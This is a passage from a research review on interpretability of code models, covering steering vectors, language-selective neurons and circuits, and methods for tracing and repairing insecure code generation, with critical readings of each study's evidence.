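Both studies also had a clear contrast between right and wrong answers. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) used a less suitable contrast. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix C++ programs repeatedly, and built a vector from programs the model confidently judged buggy and programs it confidently judged bug-free. Adding the vector made the model look for more bugs, and some of its edits referred to code that wasn't in the program. Subtracting it stopped all editing, which preserved every correct program but fixed none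 of the faulty ones.

The vector therefore controlled how readily the model edited code, not whether its edits were correct. This makes sense because the contrast came from the model's own judgements, not from test results. Stopping the edits could still be useful, because in one unsteered setting that started from correct programs, an editing step broke a working program 42% of the time and repaired a broken one only 4% of the time.

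In both successful studies, the models also had the ability already. In one, they had predicted the right type before the edits. In the other, some heads favoured the right number of brackets even in models that always wrote the wrong number. Rai and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests that amplifying heads may not help when the ability is missing. Amplifying 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction. GPT-2 XL had gone from 0% to about 100% on brackets, however, so a starting score of 0% is not enough to tell whether an ability is missing or hidden.

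### Can steering add an ability?

A constant steering vector contains no information about the particular program. If the same vector restores `str` in one program and `dict` in another, the model must have computed which type each program needed. Success on varied examples is therefore good evidence that the model could already infer the correct types without steering.

Correcting an error by steering is weak evidence that steering could add a new ability, because the later layers keep the same weights. Steering adds a constant vector to the input of those layers but doesn't change the function they compute, whereas fine-tuning can. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, and reports that training both together worked better than either alone. Steering could still produce unfamiliar behaviour, for example by activating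 a neuron that is inactive on all ordinary inputs. But using a library the model has never seen requires many specific facts, and a constant vector is unlikely to supply them all.

The effect of changing activations can depend heavily on the model's later computation. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a model stops and revises its own reasoning, by comparing a base model with a version trained further in reasoning. Both models represented a direction that only the reasoning model used to backtrack. A vector built from the base model's activations caused backtracking in the reasoning model, but neither this vector nor one from the reasoning model caused it in the base model.

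The evidence is harder to interpret when researchers train the vector instead of averaging activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains vectors that make a base model's next tokens match those of a reasoning model. Such vectors could carry some information from the reasoning model, so a success would be weaker evidence of what the base model could already do.

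Steering may bring out an existing ability in a different way than the model normally would. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with vectors made from the average outputs of selected attention heads. They gave Llama examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the answers shuffled, then added a vector to restore the correct translation. The vector had 82% of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at that layer and every later one. But it was 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. When they shortened it to that length, it had less than 2% of the effect.

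When Qwen was changing verbs to the past tense, the vector was 77 times the natural length and had 54% of the effect. Three other non-random vectors of the same length worked at least as well, so the success did not depend on the direction chosen for the task.

The vectors in the type study could also add up to an unusually large change, because Lucchetti and Guha added them at five consecutive layers and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If their random vectors were the same length as the steering vectors, the comparison rules out that any disturbance works equally well. A stricter test would use vectors of the same length from unrelated coding tasks.

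## Is the choice of programming language controlled by a few components?

A code model asked to "sort a list" will usually answer in Python, even if the programmer works in Rust or C#. If a few components controlled this choice, a small edit could change the default. Existing research has found neurons that respond mostly to one language, which suggests that a model handles each language separately. But it has also found that other parts of the model represent the same program in much the same way in every language, which suggests that the model shares most of its processing across languages.

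### Neurons that respond to one language

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, ran CodeLlama-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on code in 11 languages and on English text. They recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

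Here p₁ is the first language's share of the total, and so on. Low entropy means that a neuron is selective. With three languages, a neuron that is active on 60% of Go tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the other two has an entropy of 0.51, while one that is active on 60% of tokens in all three has an entropy of 1.10.

In Llama, switching off about 400 neurons selective for a given language harmed mainly the model's predictions in that language. The effect was much less language-specific for C# and Java, and in CodeLlama only English had clearly separate neurons. Most of the selective neurons were in the first five layers, but those selective for exactly one programming language were mainly in the last three.

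*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) tested the entropy method by having Llama-3.1-8B write programs, and the method did poorly. Removing the supposed Java neurons slightly improved the model's Java. Removing the supposed Python neurons reduced its Python score by 8% and its JavaScript score by 36%.

A neuron can be active on Python without affecting what the model writes. Yin and colleagues therefore scored each neuron n on each language L by

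score(n, L) = average of |activation| × |gradient|

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes with the neuron's activation. They discarded neurons with low scores in every language and kept those whose best score was at least 1.5 times their second best. From these they took the top 1%. The search covered attention and feed-forward blocks, and in Llama it selected less than 0.7% of all neurons.

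They then set each language's neurons to zero and gave the model three attempts at each task in HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several languages. These are the results for Llama:

| Language | Neurons removed | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | After removing as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
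| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

The last column matters because removing random neurons can also lower scores a lot. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Python neurons lowered the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%, but removing random ones lowered it to 54.9%. The Go result is the most convincing because removing 315 neurons from Llama cut an ordinary Go score to almost zero, while the Python and Java scores hardly changed.

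Some sets of neurons were less specific to one language. Removing Llama's Python neurons also cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, although removing Qwen's barely affected its JavaScript score.

These experiments test whether a model can write correct code in a given language, not how it chooses one, because each HumanEval-X task specifies the language in advance. A model could need the 315 neurons to write Go while something else determines whether it writes Go or Python.

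### Representations that languages share

Yin and colleagues also compared activations for the same algorithm written in different languages. The activations were most similar in the middle of each model, at layers 8 to 15 in Llama and 31 to 43 in Qwen. A probe for details of syntax was least accurate in the same layers. They call these "concept layers" and argue that the model represents a program's logic there before converting it back into the syntax of one language.

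High similarity alone is weak evidence, because unrelated programs might also have similar activations. Yin and colleagues ran a better test, using the activations to distinguish pairs of programs that do the same job from pairs that don't. Accuracy peaked in the concept layers. At Llama's layer 9, the F1 score was 0.823, compared with 0.684 when they asked the model directly.

Kargaran and colleagues tested 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages. They counted how often a snippet was closer to its own translation than to any other snippet. By the second-to-last layer, this happened about 90% of the time. But the translations kept the same variable names, and often the same comments, so some of the matches may be due to shared words.

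In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo found individual attention heads that work across programming languages. They searched Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B for heads that, at a variable's name, attended most to its type. Each model had heads that did this in every example of Python, Java and Go, although the three languages have different syntax for types. Probes trained on one language could also identify types in the others, with accuracies from 72% to 100%.

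When North and colleagues set these heads to zero, the Python probe's accuracy on Python fell to between 30% and 55%. The Java probe still scored 85% to 98% on Java, so other components must also carry type information there. They raise the possibility that the models translate other languages into a Python-like form. They did not retrain the probes after the ablation, so the information may have changed form instead of disappearing.

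A model can have both language-specific neurons and shared representations, since writing Go requires Go's syntax but the idea of sorting is the same in every language. Lucchetti and Guha's type vectors worked on both Python and TypeScript, which is consistent with this.

Yin and colleagues used both findings to guide further training. Training only the modules that contained Python neurons raised Llama's Python score from 36% to 46%, compared with 42% for LoRA. The scores move in steps of two points, which suggests 50 tasks, so the lead over LoRA is probably two tasks. On JavaScript, LoRA did better, at 52% to 44%. The clearer benefit was that scores in other languages fell less, by an average of 2.6% compared with 7.0% for LoRA. For summarising Ruby code, they first trained the concept layers and the layers above them on Python and Java, which worked better than training on Ruby alone.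 Neither experiment changed which language the model tended to use.

### A neuron that makes the model write C++

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, changed the model's choice of programming language by amplifying a single neuron. They multiplied each feed-forward neuron's weights by the output matrix and chose the neuron most strongly associated with the token "CPP". In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this neuron was in the last of 28 layers.

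The experiment used 84 programming tasks that did not name a language, with 25 answers to each. C++ normally made up less than 10% of the answers to any task. Its share approached 100% on many tasks when the C++ neuron was amplified, and amplifying a Python neuron produced almost only Python. Amplifying the C++ neuron had a smaller effect when the prompt allowed only these two languages, because the model already used C++ about 73% of the time.

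A neuron in the last layer can affect only the scores for the next token. But the model began its answers with a label such as `cpp` or `python`, and the code after the label is normally in that language. Raising the score of one label could therefore determine the language of the whole answer. This makes the neuron a useful place to intervene, but it doesn't show that the neuron normally controls the language. Sharma and Raman found that the method was fragile and that its results depended on the neuron, the wording of the prompt and the size of the model.

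### Measuring the preference for Python

In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) made the most direct search for a small group of components that control the choice of language. They studied five base models from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families, along with their instruction-tuned versions. The alternatives to Python were Rust, C# and PHP.

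Their main test used 64 pairs of prompts, made from four simple functions such as adding two numbers. The Python prompt has the comment `# language: python`, a short function, and then the same comment again. The Rust prompt has `// language: rust` and the same function in Rust. In both cases, the next token should begin another function, so the model has to commit to a language. The researchers measured

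preference = P(target-language tokens) − P(Python tokens)

where the tokens are short lists of typical syntax, such as `fn` for Rust and `def` for Python. The result lies between −1 and 1. For CodeLlama, it was 0.818 on the Rust prompts and −0.693 on the Python prompts, a separation of 1.511. The average separation over all the base models and languages was about 1.6, and instruction tuning increased it in every case.

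Because each prompt names its language, a large separation mostly shows that the model follows the label. On ten requests with no label, the models still leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and language, but much more weakly (−0.01 to −0.39). *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses a similar measure for human languages, based on the first tokens of an answer, and warns that it is only a proxy for the default language.

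### Searching for a circuit

For each combination of model and language, Kumar and colleagues searched for a circuit in five steps:

1. Replace each attention head or feed-forward block with its average activation, and rank the components by how much the preference for the target language falls.
2. Keep the top 12 or 40. This number is the search's budget.
3. Copy each remaining component's activation from the target-language run into the Python run, and measure the shift towards the target language.
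4. Add components in order of their individual shifts until the total reaches 90% of the effect of copying all the candidates.
5. Compare the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size.

With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 0.75 positive results on average, so they also corrected for the number of tests. Finally, they tried steering by adding each component's average difference between the two kinds of prompt, at strengths from 1 to 8.

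| Result | Base models, budget 12 | Base models, budget 40 | Instruction-tuned models, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit beats random sets | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Patching reverses the preference | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Steering makes target syntax the top token | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

With a budget of 40, the preference in the base models appears to have a small circuit, and steering appears to work at least some of the time. A researcher who tried only a budget of 12 would conclude the opposite on both points.

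A search with a larger budget could still find a small circuit. For PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the search found nothing useful with a budget of 12, but with a budget of 40 it found three feed-forward blocks and one attention head that together reversed the preference. Four components would have fit within the smaller budget, so at least one of them probably ranked below twelfth in the first step. In DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, however, the successful C# circuit was large, containing 39 of the 40 candidates.

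Beating random sets is also an easy test to pass. Four of the six successful circuits shifted the preference by less than 0.07, but reversing it would have taken a shift of about 0.7 to 0.9. Such small shifts can be statistically significant when the 64 prompt pairs are variations on four functions. The circuits also consisted mainly of feed-forward blocks, whereas CodeLlama has 1,024 attention heads and only 32 such blocks. If the random sets were drawn from all the components, a set of 12 would average 0.4 feed-forward blocks. A fairer control would match the type of component as well as the number.

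Five other circuits had a significant effect in the wrong direction, making the model favour Python more. In all five cases, the search had failed to find a smaller subset and returned every candidate. Kumar and colleagues attribute these results to a failed search rather than to components that oppose the target language. They argue that late activations from the middle of a C# function, for example, are not meaningful just after a Python label. This is plausible, but returning every candidate is not always a sign of failure. The largest shift in the study, 1.27 for Rust in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, also came from using all 12 candidates.

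### Steering that works without damage

Steering succeeded in 9 of the 45 combinations in the table. Three of them needed only a strength of 1, which means adding the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. Four needed a strength of at least 4, which made the models' output repetitive. When Kumar and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B towards C# at this strength, about 126 pieces of C# syntax appeared in answers to unrelated prompts, including a translation into French.

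They therefore looked for the highest safe strength in the two Qwen models. A strength was safe if the target language appeared where the prompt asked for it and stayed out of the unrelated answers. For the 7B model, the highest safe strength was 8 for Rust, 4 for PHP and 0 for C#. But with a budget of 40, steering this model towards Rust never made Rust syntax the top token, even at a strength of 8. If both tests used the same components, steering was safe and effective in only two of the six combinations of Qwen model and language, both for PHP.

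### Why the budget and the prompts matter

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 128 pairs of real programs from XLCoST, a collection of code in several languages. The separation fell from about 1.6 to 0.01 or less, and no circuit or intervention had a clear effect. The models may still have had a preference, because they measured it wherever the code happened to end, and at most of those points the next token would not be a keyword such as `def` in any language. A fairer test would measure the preference only where a new function is about to begin.

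The choice of prompts can also change which components a search finds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits, and that even a new sample of prompts from the same template can change the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes part of this variation to the score cut-off for keeping a component. If two components score 0.301 and 0.299 and the cut-off falls between them, a tiny change in the data can swap which one is kept.

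The circuits are not arbitrary, though. When *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices behind a search, the resulting circuits differed less than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. Some behaviours give very stable results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent whether something is alive, repeated its search on three samples of prompts, and any two of the resulting circuits shared between 80% and 100% of their connections.

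A claim that a behaviour is localised should therefore cover a range of budgets. Patching every component would reproduce nearly all of the target-language run, so success at that budget would mean little. It is more useful to measure how quickly the effect grows as the budget rises from one component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, scores each method by the area under the curve of effect against budget, so that no single budget decides the result. Kumar and colleagues tested only two budgets, which is enough to show that the budget matters but not where the effect levels off.

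*CIRCUS* (2026) reruns a circuit search with different settings and reports how often each part of the circuit appears. Doing the same with different sets of prompts would separate components that respond to one template from those that matter more generally.

### Redundant cues and the lack of a single control point

Kumar and colleagues suggest that models have no compact control for the programming language because code contains so many clues to it. Even their short Python prompts contain the language's name, a comment symbol and a complete function.

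Suppose three components each respond to one of these clues, and each adds 1 to Python's lead over Rust, for a total lead of 3. Copying one component's activation from the Rust run changes its contribution to −1, which reduces the lead to 1, so the model still writes Python. Copying two reduces the lead to −1, and the model switches to Rust. No component controls the choice alone, so a search limited to one component will find nothing that changes the answer.

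The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Kumar and colleagues steered CodeLlama towards Rust with 12 components, then left out one component at a time. The model always wrote Rust, which they take as a sign of redundancy. But the prompts explicitly asked for Rust, and the model also wrote it every time without steering, so the test could not have shown that any component was necessary. Removing the clues from the prompt one by one and repeating the search would be more informative.

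If the clues are redundant, changing the whole residual stream should work better than changing a few components, because one vector can counteract all the clues at once. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* provides some support for this. The researchers took the mean difference in activations between prompts in the two languages and added it at every token in one layer. This strongly shifted the choice between Python and C++ in CodeGemma-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but was less consistent in Llama-3.1-8B. It often worked even when the prompt asked for the other language. Common languages and libraries were easier to induce than rare ones.

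A language model judged which language each answer used, not whether the code worked, so the effect on correctness is unknown. The two studies also used different prompts and target languages. Both included Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so steering that model by component and by layer on the same prompts would directly test the redundancy explanation.

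## Can insecure code generation be traced to a component and repaired?

A language model can write code with a security flaw, then identify the flaw and supply a fix when a programmer asks about the same code. Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, argues that more training on secure code is the wrong remedy, because the model already has the knowledge but fails to apply it while writing. If so, adjusting a few components might be enough to correct the problem.

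### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

Evidence is mixed on whether models recognise flaws in the code they generate. The trade news site SecurityBrief describes an audit in which models sometimes described the correct defence in their planning notes but then wrote vulnerable code. Dolcetti et al. (2026), however, found that models were very poor at detecting safety problems in generated code, although they could often fix the code when given information about the likely flaw.

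A model's activations may contain information about security flaws that its answers don't reveal. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a program had a particular flaw, with a description of the flaw and four examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while a linear probe on its activations was right 79% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version was right only 40% of the time, partly because about a quarter of its replies contained no usable answer, while the probe reached 82%.

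Yu and colleagues conclude that the models represent these flaws better than prompting suggests. But the comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on roughly 50 to 150 labelled programs and the prompt contained only four. Probes also do less well on real code. The probe in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* scored a vulnerable function above its corrected version in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

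### Five kinds of flaw

Security researchers classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that gives each type a number. CWE-295, for example, covers programs that don't properly check a server's identity:

```python
requests.get(url, verify=False)   # vulnerable
requests.get(url)                 # safe
```

The first line turns off the check, so an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as the server. Both lines normally return the same page, so either would pass an ordinary test.

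Yan and Yao studied this flaw and four others in Python:

| Label | Flaw | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 | Path traversal | Opening a file name from a user without checking it, so `../` can lead to private files |
| CWE-079 | Cross-site scripting | Putting a user's text into a web page unchanged, so it can run as a script |
| CWE-094 | Code injection | Running a user's text as code, for example with `eval` |
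| CWE-295 | Improper certificate validation | Turning off the check of a server's identity |
| CWE-502 | Unsafe deserialisation | Loading untrusted data with `pickle`, which can run code hidden in it |

### Which heads favour safe code?

To find the components involved, Yan and Yao first collected pairs of safe and vulnerable programs for the same tasks. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each task ten times with an ordinary prompt and ten times with a prompt that asked for a flaw, then labeled the answers with CodeQL. This gave 9,342 pairs. They used only the 4,260 pairs in which both programs came from the same ordinary prompt for the probes and steering vectors, so that differences between the prompts would not affect them.

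Probes on the residual stream distinguished safe code from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the flaw. The most accurate probes were at layers 9 to 11 for four of the flaws and at the last of the 32 layers for certificate validation. Results for probes on single attention heads varied far more between flaws. 960 of the 1,024 heads reached 65% accuracy for certificate validation, but none did for path traversal.

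The causal test measured how much each head contributes to the model's preference for the safe program:

preference = average log-probability per token of the safe program − the same for the vulnerable program

If the preference for safe code is 0.10 normally and 0.06 with one head set to zero, that head contributes 0.04 to the preference. The heads with the largest effects were scattered across the layers, and probe accuracy did not predict well which heads these were. For path traversal, this may be partly because the probes ranked the heads poorly, since no head's probe was very accurate.

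### Why security and correctness need a joint score

A model can score higher on security by writing programs that do nothing, because a program that consists only of comments has no vulnerabilities. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) put a comment about security in front of each task. The share of StarCoder2-7B's programs that counted as secure rose from 61% to 82%, but the share that worked fell from 73% to 20%. Models given this comment often wrote only comments. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues criticise the common practice of scoring security and functionality separately, and question whether reported gains reflect reasoning about security or only the matching of surface patterns.

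Yan and Yao therefore combine the vulnerability rate V, from CodeQL, with the correctness rate C, from a GPT-4.1 judge that agreed with a human on 93% of a sample:

combined score = C × (1 − V)

The combined score, (1 − V) × C, equals the share of programs that are both safe and correct only if flaws and errors occur independently. For cross-site scripting before steering, 54.9% of programs were vulnerable (V) and 90.2% were correct (C). This gives a combined score of 40.7%, but the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 45%.

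### Steering at probe-ranked and causal heads

The steering experiments used 274 tasks from a separate benchmark, SecCodePLT. Yan and Yao added the average difference between safe and vulnerable activations at one of three places: the layer with the best probe, the heads with the best probes, or the heads with the largest causal effects. These are the averages over the five flaws, calculated from the best setting for each:

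| Where they added the vector | Change in vulnerability rate | Change in correctness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | | | 32.3 |
| Best layer | −13.0 | +1.8 | 43.6 |
| Heads with the best probes | −8.8 | +6.0 | 42.2 |
| Heads with the largest effects | −20.8 | −6.1 | 42.2 |

Steering the causal heads reduced vulnerabilities more than twice as much as steering the probe-ranked ones. On cross-site scripting, it cut the rate from 54.9% to 17.6%, while steering the probe-ranked heads cut it only to 52.9%. For security alone, this supports Yan and Yao's conclusion that causal tests find better places to intervene. But steering the causal heads also lost enough correct programs to cancel the advantage, and steering a whole layer, which needs no search for heads, did slightly better than either on the combined score. The choice of causal heads also depended on the probes, because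 Yan and Yao tested only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes.

### Adding a second direction for correctness

Yan and Yao's main method, DuoSteer, tries to recover the lost correctness with a second vector. They collected about 400 pairs of programs for each flaw in which both programs were safe but only one was correct. The average difference between them gives a correctness vector that should contain little about security. They then searched for the heads that most affect correctness, and added each vector at its own heads:

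z becomes z + α₁ · v_safe / σ + α₂ · v_correct / σ

Here z is a head's output and σ is its standard deviation. A head in only one of the two sets receives only that set's vector.

Suppose each unit of the safety vector raises safe code's lead over vulnerable code by 1 but lowers correct code's lead over incorrect code by 0.5. The leads start at −1.5 and 0.6, so the program is correct but vulnerable. Adding two units of the safety vector changes the leads to 0.5 and −0.4, which makes the program safe but incorrect. If adding one unit of the correctness vector then raises the second lead by 0.8 without changing the first, the leads become 0.5 and 0.4, and the program is both safe and correct.

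The results varied greatly between flaws:

| Flaw | Vulnerable | Correct | Combined score, unsteered | Best settings | Held-out settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | 48.9 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 40.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 12.5 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | 38.8 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
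| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 20.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

Yan and Yao chose the strengths and numbers of heads for the percentages and the "best settings" column on the evaluation tasks themselves. These results therefore show what the method can reach, not what a user should expect. For the last column, they chose the settings on 100 separate pairs per flaw, and the average gain fell only from 25.5 points to 22.7. Results for path traversal still got worse, and the gain on code injection shrank to less than a point. Each flaw had only 51 to 70 tasks, and even with the best settings, the 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero only for cross-site scripting and deserialisation.

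The striking deserialisation result depends on how the model generates text. The table uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. With ordinary random sampling, the combined score rose from 9.7 to 39.6, a large improvement but far below the 94.1 reached with greedy decoding. The gain was also smaller when measured by unit tests (from 62.7% to 88.2%) than by the GPT-4.1 judge. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same method cut the vulnerability rate for deserialisation from 35.3% to 11.8%.

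Yan and Yao suggest that path traversal did not improve because programs avoid it in too many different ways. In 71% of the deserialisation pairs, the safe program replaces a dangerous call with a safer one, so the differences between activations probably point in similar directions and add up when averaged. In 64% of the path traversal pairs, the fix followed no clear pattern. A program can check the file name, restrict access to one folder or use a database, and averaging such different solutions may leave a weak vector. The explanation is plausible, but Yan and Yao arrived at it after seeing the results, which cover only five flaws. Code injection doesn't fit it well, because most of its pairs also replace a dangerous call, yet steering helped little. Yan and Yao suggest that those replacements were too varied.

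### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Yan and Yao also tried listing the likely pitfalls in the prompt. For deserialisation, this cut the vulnerability rate to 11.8% but left only 15.7% of the programs correct. For cross-site scripting, it reached a combined score of 72.8, close to DuoSteer's 75.9 with held-out settings. Over all five flaws, prompting averaged 33.4, barely above the unsteered model.

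Fine-tuning all the weights on 5,000 safe and correct programs averaged 27.4, worse than the unmodified model, and raised the rate of cross-site scripting flaws to 70.6%. Fine-tuning can probably do better than this, because Yan and Yao trained one model for all five flaws in a single run of about 18 minutes but adjusted the steering for each flaw separately.

More structured instructions may work better than a list of pitfalls. In the audit SecurityBrief describes, simply asking the model to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in existing code repositories. Requiring the model to write out possible threats first brought the share of secure and working answers to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%. These steps don't require access to the model's activations, but the model has to generate more text.

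### One layer or many heads?

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, an April 2026 preprint by Sandoval and colleagues, gives a much simpler account of where the fault lies. According to the paper, a model represents the risky pattern from its early layers on, but the signal has no effect until the final layer, where the pressure to produce fluent, well-formatted code overrides it. Adding a steering vector for each type of flaw at that layer reduced insecure code by up to 74%, but this best case doesn't show how much a typical flaw improves.

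Scattered heads and a single decisive layer could be part of the same process. Suppose heads in several middle layers together raise safe code's lead over vulnerable code by 2, and the final layer lowers it by 3. The lead is then −1, so the model writes the vulnerable version. Strengthening the heads by 75% raises their contribution to 3.5 and the lead to 0.5. Adding 1.5 at the final layer also raises the lead to 0.5. Since both repairs work, the success of either doesn't show where the fault began. Success at the final layer is especially weak evidence, because a vector added there acts almost directly on the scores for the next token.

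The two accounts conflict on whether the signal is inactive before the final layer. If it were inactive, changing the middle layers should make little difference. But Yan and Yao reduced cross-site scripting flaws from 54.9% to 23.5% by steering at layer 10 alone. This doesn't settle the question, because an added vector might work even where the natural signal is too weak to matter. Their ablations are more direct evidence, since zeroing a head removes something the model was already using.

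Other studies disagree about the best layer. Yu and colleagues found that corrections worked best at the last block of their Qwen model, which fits Sandoval's account. Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B had a strong effect at layers 13 to 15 and almost none in late layers. But they tested this by having the model choose between a safe and a vulnerable program labelled A and B, so the result may apply to judging code and not to writing it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, trained probes at every layer and report that signs of vulnerability can be spread across layers and become harder to detect near the output. This would fit a late step that weakens the signal, but not a signal that exists in only one place.

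On present evidence, many heads influence security in Llama-3.1-8B, and the final layer may be a convenient place to correct some flaws in some models. The claim that the failure occurs in one layer needs a stronger test. Researchers could copy the final layer's own contribution from a run that produces safe code into a run that produces vulnerable code, then do the same for the middle heads. If Sandoval is right, only the final-layer copy should change the program. Sandoval lists the stability of the result across models as an open question, and acknowledges in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026) that other unsafe behaviours may not be confined to one layer.

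### What other repairs change and what they cost

Most other methods also change activations during generation, but they differ in where and when. Yu and colleagues add a correction only when a probe detects a risk, while Wendlinger and colleagues add the same vector at every token. *GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model's weights by retraining a small set of neurons.

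| Method | What changes | Preparation | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Yao | Outputs of selected heads | Hundreds of labelled pairs and tests of 256 heads for each flaw | Vector additions at those heads |
| Yu and colleagues | Output of one block, when a probe detects a risk | About 50 to 150 labelled programs for each flaw | One probe per flaw at every token |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Residual stream at one layer | 50 pairs of programs | One vector addition |
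| Thang and colleagues | Weights of 50 neurons in each linear layer | Two passes through the training data | None |

Correcting only when necessary helps to protect ordinary code. Yu and colleagues also make each correction smaller as the answer gets longer, because the changes otherwise accumulate. They removed each safeguard in turn from one version of their method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Version | Secure programs | HumanEval Pass@1 |
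|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Correction at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Corrections that don't shrink | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The last version is the most secure but loses about ten points on HumanEval, the same trade-off that Yan and Yao found. The published summary gives gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 on HumanEval, but these come from two different versions. The version with the largest security gain improved HumanEval by only 1.3 points. The benefit was much smaller in the other two models, at most 1.2 points with 3 billion parameters and 0.7 with 14 billion, perhaps because their code was more secure to begin with. Applying corrections from the 14-billion-parameter coding model to the general-purpose model of the same size reduced the general-purpose model's share of secure programs from 63.6% to 58.2%.

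Wendlinger and colleagues' method, SCS-Code, is simpler. They measure the share of programs that are both secure and working, which steering raised by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points in six models. The smallest gains may be noise, because steering in the opposite direction also raised the share by almost a point in two of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 52.9% with steering, 59.2% with a method that forces or forbids particular keywords, and 61.6% with both. The keyword method is harder to extend to new tasks because people have to write rules for each one.

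In *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*, El Husseini, Izza and colleagues (2026) argue instead that models explicitly learn vulnerable patterns and use them while writing code. Their tool, thea, therefore intercepts the model's access to those patterns rather than strengthening a signal for security. In Llama 3.1, it improved security by around 15% across 30 types of flaw. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, fell by 43%, SQL injections by 30% and uses of weak random numbers by 11%. Where a repair is unreliable, they propose using the model's representations of the vulnerable patterns to warn the programmer.

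Any method that adds a vector can also subtract it. Yan and Yao warn that reversing their safety vector could make a model write more vulnerable code, and Wendlinger and colleagues found it easier to steer a model's choices towards vulnerable programs than towards safe ones. This requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer their models only through an online service don't normally provide.

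### Retraining only selected neurons

GoodVibe requires no extra computation during generation. Thang and colleagues ask the model to label programs as secure or insecure, then use gradients to find the 50 neurons in each linear layer that most affect its answer. A neuron here is one output of any linear layer, including those in attention blocks. They train only these neurons on secure programs and make similar neurons share an update. This adjusts about 1.9 million parameters on average, compared with 6.2 million for LoRA and 9 billion for full fine-tuning.

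GoodVibe raised the average share of programs judged secure from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. LoRA reached 87.4% and 75.3%. In C++, LoRA did better than GoodVibe on four of the six models, and GoodVibe matched LoRA's average only because it did much better on CodeLlama.

Thang and colleagues conclude that reasoning about security is concentrated in a small group of neurons. A control experiment only partly supports this. Training randomly chosen neurons instead of the selected ones gave a security rate 24.0 points lower in C++ and 14.9 points lower in Java, so the choice of neurons matters. But training random neurons still raised the C++ security rate to about 64%, so more than half of the improvement there did not depend on which neurons were trained. The method also selects the same number of neurons in every layer, so it can't show whether some layers matter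 more than others.

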